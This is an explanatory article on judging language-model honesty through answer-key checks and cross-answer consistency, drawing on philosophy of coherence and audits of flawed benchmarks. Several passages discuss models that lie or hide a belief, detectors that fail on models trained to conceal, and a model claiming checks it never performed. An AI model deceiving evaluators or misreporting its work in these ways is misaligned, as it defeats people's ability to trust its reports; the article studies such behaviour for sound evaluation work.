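# Judging Language Model Honesty with Benchmark Checks and Cross-Answer Consistency

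## Accuracy, belief and honesty, and the two ways of checking them

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and answers written prompts one word or word fragment at a time. Developers and researchers claim that particular models are capable or honest, and an evaluator can check such claims in two ways. The evaluator can compare a model's answers with independently established results, or ask it many questions, or one question many times, and see whether the answers agree. A model can be well informed without being honest, or the reverse, so it matters which property a test measures.

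### One question, five cases

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering society's prize, in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose an evaluator asks a model this question five times, each in a new conversation. The runs in the table are invented.

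| Case | Five answers | What the model believes | True answers | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | Sugeno every time | Sugeno | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Right but unstable | Sugeno, Hopfield, Sugeno, Sugeno, Kohonen | Nothing settled | 3 of 5 | No belief to report or hide |
| Wrong and stable | Hopfield every time | Hopfield | 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Wrong and unstable | Hopfield, Kohonen, Hinton, Hopfield, Grossberg | Nothing settled | 0 of 5 | No belief to report or hide |
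| Knows, and says something else | Hopfield every time | Sugeno | 0 of 5 | No |

Real examples of the unstable patterns are easy to find. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, under identical instructions, sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines the wrong and stable pattern, which it calls a self-consistent error, as a wrong answer for which 15 random samples all mean the same as the answer the model gives when it always picks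 its most probable next word.

If we have only one answer and it is "Hopfield", the model may hold a false belief, may have guessed, may usually get this right, or may know the answer is Sugeno and have some reason to hide it. A single "Sugeno" doesn't show that the model knows the answer either, because a guesser will sometimes get it right. Repeating the question helps to tell settled answers from guesses, and an answer key tells true answers from false ones. But even together, these checks can't distinguish a model that honestly believes the answer is Hopfield from one that is lying, if both answer "Hopfield" five times.

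A detector that spotted the lie directly would fix this, but three of the four detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026) performed much worse on models trained to hide a belief. The fourth avoided a sharp drop partly because of how the researchers had built the test.

### What makes a statement a lie

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are true. Honesty is saying what one believes, and a lie is an assertion that contradicts the speaker's belief. It may seem odd, but under these definitions an honest statement can be false and a lie can be true.

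The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples that show the difference between accuracy and honesty. A man who says the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards demand that the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tell them where his comrade Gris is. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but he still lied. Similarly, a model that wrongly believed the answer to a SimpleQA question was Hopfield, and answered Sugeno in order to mislead, would be lying, but SimpleQA would mark its answer correct.

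The traditional philosophical definition of lying is a little narrower. It also requires that the speaker intend the listener to take the statement as true, though no definition is universally accepted. Intention is very hard to test in a model. The word "assertion" partly serves the same purpose, since a model that writes a villain's dialogue for a novel is not asserting the villain's claims. Neither definition covers misleading truths. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. A test for lies would not count Mary's answer as one, so a good score on such a test does not rule out other kinds of deception.

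### Belief in a working sense

All of this depends on the notion of belief. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs, and whether a model that contradicts itself breaks any norm. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained only to predict text need not be coherent, because its task is to match text that contradicts itself. They argue that further training for truthfulness can make truth the aim of the model's internal states, and that states with this aim should be coherent. They also raise, but do not resolve, the objection that such training rewards whatever human raters take to be true.

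Honesty can be tested without settling whether models really have beliefs. For these tests, a belief is what a model asserts stably when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition to measure lying under pressure. By this definition, the unstable rows of the table contain no belief, and a guess is not a lie, although a guess stated flatly misleads people about how sure the model is.

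Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat whether even the working sense of "belief" is justified as a question about prediction. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From one group of responses they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

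That is decent support for describing strong models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no unknowns. But the belief may be a property of the conversation more than of the model. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason first and then sampled probabilities, about half the variation within a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that model beliefs depend on context far more than human beliefs do, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

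The working sense of belief has a more serious gap. If a model hides a fact under neutral questioning as well as under pressure, the evaluator will record the lie as the model's belief. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to "revealed belief", meaning belief as shown in answers to questions, and concede that it also fails for a model that has learned to lie.

### Direct checks

A direct check compares a model's answer with a result known independently, such as an answer key, a passing test for a piece of software, or a proof. An answer key can itself contain errors. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer with a supporting source, a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues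 estimate that about 3% of the questions in the set are flawed.

The score also depends on how the grader treats questions the model declines to answer. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got 38.2% of all questions right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of them and got 28.9% right. If only attempted questions count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher, with 44.5% right against GPT-4o's 38.0%.

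Scoring rules can discourage honesty. Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, the guesser scores higher. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting $p$ points for each wrong answer. An attempt with chance $c$ of being right then earns $c - p(1-c)$ points on average. With $p = 9$, that is positive only when $c$ is above 90%, and none of the models they tested was right on more than 90% of the questions it attempted.

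### Consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, so the evaluator does not need to know the right answer. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual procedures. The evaluator either rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays the same, or repeats the identical question and compares the outputs.

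Repeating a question is informative only if the model can answer differently. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and a setting called the temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated answers are exactly or nearly the same and their agreement means very little. Above zero, it picks a token at random, with chances proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is now the model's probability for the token and $T$ is the temperature.

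Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$. The most likely answer then appears 60% of the time, compared with 78% at $T = 0.5$ and 47% at $T = 2$. The agreement rate, which is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, therefore depends partly on the temperature the evaluator sets. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't.

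Another kind of check tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and the chance of no rain at 60%. If those numbers are the prices it would pay for tickets worth $1 when correct, it would spend $1.50 on the two tickets and collect exactly $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a model's forecasts. This method needs no record of outcomes, so it works on events that have not happened yet. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that gives rain a 10% chance and no rain a 90% chance passes even if it rains.

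### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and found that the models consistently overstated it. Second, they asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence. By the second measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated.

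A model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, report that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, stated 74% confidence on average over a set of school mathematics problems and solved 7.8% of them. Calibration still differs from accuracy. A model that is right one time in ten and says "10%" each time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless as a source of answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) links calibration to honesty, arguing that a model with calibrated answers about whether it knows something must know something about its own knowledge. That seems right, though a model may have such knowledge and still misreport it.

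AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random bad answer as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.1. It orders three of the four wrong-right pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 0.75. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.88 on wrong answers that vary, and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, for a detector that looks for disagreement between samples. An AUROC of 0.46 means the detector is slightly more likely to score the good answer in a pair as the suspicious one.

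Evaluators need to know which answers were right to calculate either number. To measure how well a consistency check finds errors, they therefore need an anchor, a set of directly checked answers that they use to interpret evidence about answers nobody can check. The questions in the anchor may not resemble the questions of interest. SimpleQA, for example, contains only short questions with a single answer that does not change over time, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that answer such questions accurately are also accurate in long answers full of facts.

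Direct checks work only on questions whose answers someone already knows, so they can't yet be used on whether an untested drug will work. Consistency checks can be used on that question as easily as on the one about the 2010 award, but they compare the model's answers only with each other, and agreement alone provably cannot establish truth. A model that answers a hundred times out of a hundred that the drug will work may be correct, mistaken or lying.

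## What agreement can and cannot prove: the theory

Philosophers were arguing about whether agreement is a sign of truth long before anyone tested a language model. Their debate was about what entitles a person to hold a belief. Suppose you believe that a drug works, and someone asks why. You mention a trial. They ask why you trust the trial, so you mention the hospital's record-keeping, and they ask why you trust that. The questions can go on for ever, lead back to something you have already said, or stop at a belief that doesn't rest on any other.

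Foundationalists think the chain of justification ends at basic beliefs, which get support from outside the set of beliefs, usually from experience. All other beliefs rest on these. Coherentists think there are no such basic beliefs. They think beliefs support one another, and a person is justified in a belief if it belongs to a set of beliefs that fit together well. Direct checks of a model follow the foundationalist pattern, and consistency checks follow the coherentist one.

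### The isolation objection

The usual objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs can be coherent, like the events of a detective novel, and have nothing to do with the world. Erik Olsson describes a related objection in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2003), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts the first. If coherence were enough for justification, a person could be justified in holding either system, and we couldn't use coherence to determine which is true.

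Both complaints apply to models. Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 200 questions about an untested drug. The first answers that the drug works, and its answers about the mechanism, the dose and the side effects all fit that claim. The second answers that the drug fails because the liver breaks it down too quickly, and its other 199 answers fit that. Both models pass the consistency check, although at least one of them is wrong. A model that lies competently would also tend to give consistent answers.

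Most coherentists saw the problem and gave a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, called these beliefs "cognitively spontaneous". One example is the belief that there is a dog in the room, which comes to you when you look up. He required a coherent system to include the belief that such beliefs are reliable. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) points out that this requirement can mean two things. If a person only has to believe that some of his beliefs come from experience, a system with no contact with the world can meet it. If some of them must actually come from experience, the system does have contact with the world, but the theory is no longer coherentist, because justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs. BonJour later accepted that coherentism fails for this reason.

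Evaluators face the same ambiguity with a model's reports on its own work. A model's claim that it checked a figure against the trial report may be consistent with all its other statements even if the model never checked it. To find out whether it did, the evaluator needs evidence beyond the model's statements, such as a log of the files it opened.

### Haack's crossword

In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), Susan Haack proposed a middle position called foundherentism. It keeps the foundationalist idea that experience helps to justify beliefs and the coherentist idea that beliefs can support each other. She compares this to a crossword, in which the clues stand for the evidence of experience and the crossing entries stand for a person's other beliefs. When someone tests a language model, direct checks correspond to the clues.

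A three-by-three crossword can show why clues matter. If the rows are BIT, ICE and TEN, the columns are also BIT, ICE and TEN. The same is true of SPA, PAN and ANY. Both grids fit at every crossing, but they differ in all nine squares. As the University of Southampton's *Justification* remarks, you can't solve a crossword by writing in any words that fit the grid. Adding the clue "frozen water" for the middle row rules out PAN, and therefore the whole second grid. It also weakly supports BIT and TEN in the columns, which have no clues of their own, because their middle letters match the I and E in ICE. The support is weak because other words would match too, such as SIP in place of BIT.

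Haack uses three criteria to judge how well a person's evidence supports a belief, and she holds that all three are needed. The last column of this table applies them to a model.

| Haack's criterion | In the crossword | For a model's answer that a drug blocks a certain enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the evidence favours the belief | How well the entry fits its clue and the letters that cross it | How well the answer fits checked facts about the enzyme and the model's other answers about the drug |
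| How secure the reasons are, independently of the belief | How sure you would be of the crossing entries without this one | How much support the model's other answers have apart from this one |
| How comprehensive the evidence is | How much of the grid you have filled in | Whether the evaluator also asked about doses, side effects and failed trials |

The second criterion is easy to neglect in a consistency check. If the model worked out its answer about the dose by assuming that the drug blocks the enzyme, the two answers will agree, but their agreement is no reason to believe either.

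Haack follows the philosopher C. I. Lewis in holding that mutual support alone can't justify beliefs about the world, which leaves open that it can strengthen beliefs that already have some support from experience. BonJour wondered whether her position was just a mild form of foundationalism, in which experience gives basic beliefs some initial support and coherence adds more. Haack replied that mild foundationalism is incoherent, because a person's other beliefs play no part in the initial support but count afterwards.

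In Haack's picture, no entry is immune from correction. This matters to an evaluator because answer keys contain mistakes, as SimpleQA's does. If a model's answer conflicts with the key but fits many well-checked facts, the evaluator has a reason to recheck the key.

### Agreeing witnesses

In 1946 Lewis gave an example of how agreement could support a claim, in which several witnesses, none of them very reliable, separately tell the same story. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains the example's appeal by noting that it would be surprising for the witnesses to accuse the same man if they were all lying. Lewis thought each witness still needed a little credibility of his own. BonJour, in his coherentist period, thought enough agreement could establish the truth even without that credibility.

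Probability theory mostly favours Lewis. Let $A$ be the claim that Smith committed the crime. Suppose each witness accuses Smith with probability $a$ if he did it and $b$ if he didn't, and that the witnesses are independent, in the sense that once we fix whether Smith did it, what one witness says has no bearing on what another says. After $n$ witnesses have accused him, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid n \text{ reports})}{P(\text{not } A \mid n \text{ reports})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n .$$

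Suppose the initial probability that Smith did it is 10%, and that $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, so each accusation is only weak evidence. Two accusations raise the probability to 20%, and ten raise it to 86%. But if $a = b$, the last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 10% even after a thousand accusations. Olsson drew the general conclusion in *Against Coherence* that when reports are independent, coherence can't make them credible if they have no credibility individually.

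Independence matters as much as credibility. If the second witness repeats whatever the first one says, he will accuse Smith whenever the first does, whether or not Smith is guilty, so his accusation adds no evidence.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher who had used this result against coherentism, withdrew the objection in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, arguing that coherentists don't need full independence. Once the first witness has asserted a claim, the second only has to be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. He had already derived a condition of this kind in *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007). When this condition holds, witnesses who are worthless individually can be informative together.

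In one extreme case, two witnesses may each assert a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, both assert it or both stay silent, with equal chances. If it is false, exactly one asserts it, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each witness therefore asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one witness alone tells us nothing. But if both assert it, it must be true. The trouble is that it must also be true if both stay silent. Huemer shows that joint silence counts in favour of the claim in every case where joint assertion does but neither witness's assertion alone does.

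He repairs it by redefining "no credibility" to mean that a witness's report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness fails to back him up. This works, but it weakens the coherentist's position. A report now raises the probability of the claim even before the second witness has spoken, because the second witness may confirm it. Each witness therefore has some credibility in Lewis's sense.

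Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, defends coherentism in another way. He argues that coherentists can accept that a witness can be individually credible, even though they deny that a belief can be justified without inference from other beliefs. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an evaluator much. A model's answers may well be credible, but their agreement doesn't show that they are.

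Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, also proved that, under certain assumptions, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are equally reliable and the two sets were equally probable beforehand. Huemer objects to the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. The content is the same whether two witnesses each assert a claim once or one witness asserts it twice, but the agreement is evidence only in the first case. The same problem affects any consistency score computed from a model's answers alone. Five matching answers could be almost as strong as evidence from five witnesses, or no stronger than one witness repeating himself, and the text of the answers doesn't show which.

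### Contradiction proves error

Disagreement is easier to interpret. Suppose an evaluator rewords a question ten times, and the model gives one answer six times, a second answer three times and a third once. If the three answers are incompatible, at most one of them is right. The best possible case is that the most common answer is right, and even then four of the ten answers are wrong. In general,

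$$\text{share of wrong answers} \geq 1 - \text{agreement rate}.$$

The evaluator can apply this inequality without an answer key, and it also holds for averages over many questions. If the agreement rate averages 80%, at least 20% of the answers are wrong. The inequality holds only if the rewordings preserve the question's meaning, the question has only one right answer, and differing answers are incompatible. A model that says "aspirin" six times and "acetylsalicylic acid" four times has not contradicted itself, because these are two names for one drug.

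The bound is only a minimum. In the example, the true share of wrong answers is 40% if the most common answer is right, 70% if the second most common is, 90% if the third is, and 100% if none is. The invented answers about the Rosenblatt Award show how far the minimum can fall below the true share. With three Sugenos, one Hopfield and one Kohonen, the minimum is 40%, which is also the true share because Sugeno is correct. In the wrong and unstable case, the most common answer was Hopfield, with two of the five, so the minimum is 60%, although all five were wrong. When the model gave the same answer five times, the minimum is zero, whether that answer was the correct Sugeno or the incorrect Hopfield.

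So inconsistency proves error, while consistency by itself proves nothing. A contradiction doesn't show dishonesty either, since the model may have been guessing.

### What two matching answers are worth

Agreement becomes useful evidence once we know how often the model is right and how varied its mistakes are. Let $r$ be the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and let $c$, the collision probability, be the chance that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question are the same. Suppose for now that $r$ is the same for every question and that the samples are independent.

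Take $r = 0.6$ and imagine 100 pairs of answers. On average both answers are right in 36 pairs, both are wrong in 16, and the remaining 48 contain one of each. The 36 right pairs all agree, and so do a fraction $c$ of the 16 wrong pairs. If there are nine equally likely wrong answers, then $c = 1/9$ and about 1.8 of the wrong pairs agree, so agreed answers are right 36 times out of 37.8, or 95% of the time. If the mistakes are much less varied, with $c = 0.77$, about 12.3 wrong pairs agree and the figure falls to 75%. The general formula is

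$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{two samples agree}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2 c}.$$

| Accuracy of one answer, $r$ | $c = 1/9$ | $c = 0.77$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Some of these values are lower than the accuracy of a single answer. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.77$, an answer that the model gives twice is right only 19% of the time, because the model is more likely to repeat a mistake than to repeat the truth. If the first answer is right, the second matches it with probability $r$. If the first is wrong, the second matches it with probability $(1-r)c$. Agreement therefore counts in favour of an answer only if

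$$r > (1-r)c,$$

which is Huemer's condition for witnesses, applied to two samples. The bottom left entry of the table is Lewis's witness with no credibility. A model that picks at random among ten options has $r = 0.1$ and $c = 1/9$, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and agreement leaves the chance of being right at 10%.

An evaluator can't work out $r$ and $c$ from the agreement rate alone. About 48% of pairs agree when $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.77$, and also when $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.80$. The evaluator can't distinguish these two models by that rate, yet agreed answers are right 75% of the time for the first and 19% for the second. To distinguish them, someone has to find out which answers are wrong, as researchers do when they measure collision probabilities in real models.

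Assuming that $r$ is the same for every question usually makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, so that it still averages 0.6. With $c = 0.77$, agreed answers are right 70% of the time instead of 75%, because many agreements are repeated mistakes on the hard questions. In the extreme case, the model always gives the right answer on 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the others. Every pair then agrees, and agreed answers are right 60% of the time, as often as single answers, no matter how many times each question is repeated.

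### When disagreement equals error

A well-known result seems to offer a way round all this. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, estimated how often image classifiers were wrong without using labels for the test images. They trained a network twice with different random choices and counted how often the two copies disagreed on the same unlabelled images. This disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

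The rate at which two classifiers disagree need not equal their error rate. When they disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, but it can be anything below that. Two networks that are each wrong a third of the time could disagree on no images at all or on two thirds of them. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained copies of a network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the copies differed in both their training images and their starting weights, the error rate averaged 33.6% and the disagreement rate 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. The second result is more surprising, because copies trained on identical images might be expected to make the same mistakes.

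Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. The proof is short when there are only two classes, say cats and dogs. Imagine training a very large number of copies, and consider all the images that a share $q$ of them call a cat. Two randomly chosen copies disagree about such an image if one says cat and the other says dog, or the reverse, so the chance that they disagree is

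$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Calibration means that a share $q$ of these images are cats. On those, a random copy is wrong with probability $1-q$. On the others, which make up a share $1-q$, it is wrong with probability $q$. The total error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. If 80% of the copies say cat, both rates are 32%. Since the two rates are equal for every value of $q$, they are also equal over all the images together.

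The result also covers two answers sampled from a single model, provided the model's probabilities for its answers are calibrated. That makes it relevant to language models, though the experiments used image classifiers.

The theorem depends on the calibration condition, and Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that it follows almost immediately from that condition. Jiang and colleagues' disagreement is the error rate that the model's own probabilities predict, and calibration is the assumption that those predictions are right. Kirsch and Gal give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 20% to a class that occurs 70% of the time. Two samples from this model disagree 32% of the time, but a single sample is wrong 62% of the time. The model that always repeats itself is also miscalibrated, since its answers never disagree but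 40% of them are wrong.

When calibration is imperfect, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't be larger than a particular measure of the calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, when everything differed between the copies, that measure was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012. But computing the calibration error requires the right labels, so Kirsch and Gal call the method circular. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a preprint of the criticism.

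Calibration confirmed on one set of questions may not hold on another. Kirsch and Gal found that groups of networks became less calibrated on the images where they disagreed more, even when the test images resembled the training images. Those are the cases where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from the ones they had learned from. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, disagreement usually stayed close to error, but not when they learned from photographs and were tested on cartoons or sketches, or learned from sketches and were tested on photographs.

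Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview was roughly calibrated on SimpleQA, which is encouraging for language models. However, they measured this only for the most common answer to each question, and the theorem needs the less common answers to be calibrated too. The result also doesn't show that the model is calibrated on questions about drug trials. To confirm the condition there, an evaluator would need labelled answers to a random sample of those questions.

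### Does the explanation guide the action?

When a model explains what it is doing during a task, people tend to take a coherent explanation as a sign of competence. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether that inference holds for Claude Opus 4.5, using GPT-5.2 as a cross-check. In each round, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result. Chacón Sartori scored separately whether the change improved performance and whether the measurements moved in the way the explanation implied.

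The model's first task was to speed up ten small numerical programs by choosing from 12 hints to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. It received only coarse indicators of what was happening inside the processor, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, or cache. The second task was to adjust the training settings, or hyperparameters, of a small image classifier by choosing from 24 possible changes. For this task, the model received direct information about how well training was going.

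| Task | Change improved performance | Explanation matched the measurements | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% | +31 |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 |

On one of the compiler programs, the model said that its changes would reduce cache misses. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed, so the improvement must have had some other cause. In the training task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new optimisation method had made training unstable, but its remedy didn't work, and the classifier's error measure on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

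The difference between the two tasks is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3. The interval is well above zero, but the true difference could be as small as about half the reported one or as large as one and a half times it. Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe, but acknowledges that the tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of available changes and how much reliable advice about each task the model had probably seen in training. A comparison of only two tasks can't separate these explanations.

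Chacón Sartori assumed coherence rather than measuring it, because the required output format made the model lay out its reasoning in order. A wrong explanation can earn credit when a measurement happens to move the right way, and he estimates that the absolute scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 points. A side experiment on the compiler task varied how many past rounds the model could see. Average success was 33% with five rounds and 20% with ten, and the paper doesn't explain why these figures are so far below the headline 72%. Given these problems, and because this is one author's result, it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers. The more modest claim, that a model can act successfully on a wrong explanation or fail after a correct one, is believable and needs only a few clear cases to support it.

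Chacón Sartori uses the experiments to argue that Haack's combination of clues and crossings is not enough for understanding, because someone can fill in the right word and still be unable to use it. He adds a third condition, basing, which requires that the model act as it does because of its explanation.

Haack's theory already contains part of this. She holds that how justified a person is depends on why he believes something as well as what he believes, so if two people share a belief, the one whose belief rests on stronger evidence is more justified. The University of Colorado's *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification* explains the underlying distinction between the mental states causally related to a belief and the propositions that can logically support it. Chacón Sartori adds the link from the belief to the action.

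His experiments don't measure that link, however. If 72% of the changes worked and 41% of the explanations were right, both happened in somewhere between 13% and 41% of the rounds, and the two percentages alone can't narrow that range. Even a round in which both went well could be a coincidence. A better test would be to replace the model's explanation with a different one and see whether the model then chose a different change. If it chose the same compiler hint regardless, its explanation would not be evidence of why it acted, however well the explanation fitted the measurements.

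## How far benchmarks can be trusted as anchors: evidence from audits

To treat agreement between a model's answers as evidence, an evaluator needs to know how often the model is right and how often its mistakes coincide. Only an anchor can supply those figures, and in practice the anchor is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Since 2024, several groups have rechecked well-known benchmarks task by task and found that in some benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks were faulty.

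### Wrong answer keys

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about 30% had the wrong answer in the answer key. One faulty virology question presents sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In one formal logic question, the key marks $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as incorrect, although they mean the same thing.

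Errors like these can change which model looks best. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. But bad questions can't explain every change they report. GPT-4's score on the human sexuality questions fell from 91% to 43%. Removing bad questions could cause a drop that large only if at least 84% of the questions were bad, and even in virology only 57% were. Something else must have differed between the two sets of scores, perhaps how the software read the model's answers.

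Wrong answer keys also distort the evidence about consistency. Suppose a model gives the right answer every time on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the same wrong answer every time on each of the other 100. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over the questions, the evaluator will mark nearly 60 of the right answers as errors. Because the model repeats those answers every time, they will look exactly like self-consistent errors, and they will make up more than a third of the errors the evaluator records.

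In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models questions from 15 older, mostly easy benchmarks. To limit manual checking, they inspected only the questions where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. Excluding one image benchmark, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) and corrected the key for only 26 others. The fault therefore usually lay in the question rather than the key, as in an arithmetic problem that begins with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty.

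No model tested got everything right on most of the cleaned sets, which were named "platinum" benchmarks. One question describes someone who couldn't find a spoon, stirred their coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models of January 2025 failed to work out that "it" is the coffee. Before the cleaning, people could easily dismiss such failures as noise in the benchmark.

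Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a wrong answer key when every model agrees with it, because nobody then inspects the question. Consistency checks usually have this limit, and here it makes the paper's counts minimums.

Some questions have no single right answer, so correcting the answer key can't fix them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) audits datasets for checking factual claims. It moves ambiguous examples to a separate collection and keeps only the clear ones, with corrected labels, for scoring. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions because, despite two rounds of human answers, the original had wrong labels, uneven topic coverage and redundant questions. Redundant questions are a problem in an anchor because testing the same fact several times makes the result look more certain than it is.

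Hard questions are difficult to check because few people can answer them. FrontierMath, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that human review had found 135 problems that needed correction and 12 that had to be removed, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. The old scores were apparently too low because models were losing points for right answers.

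In Haack's terms, the crossing entries exposed misprinted clues, though someone still had to establish the right answers by other means.

### Scores above the ceiling

Wrong keys normally lower a good model's score. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%. A model that scores 94% on that benchmark must therefore match wrong keys on at least 4% of the questions. More generally, if $s$ is the score and $w$ is the share of questions with wrong keys,

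$$\text{share of questions where the model matches a wrong key} \geq s - (1-w).$$

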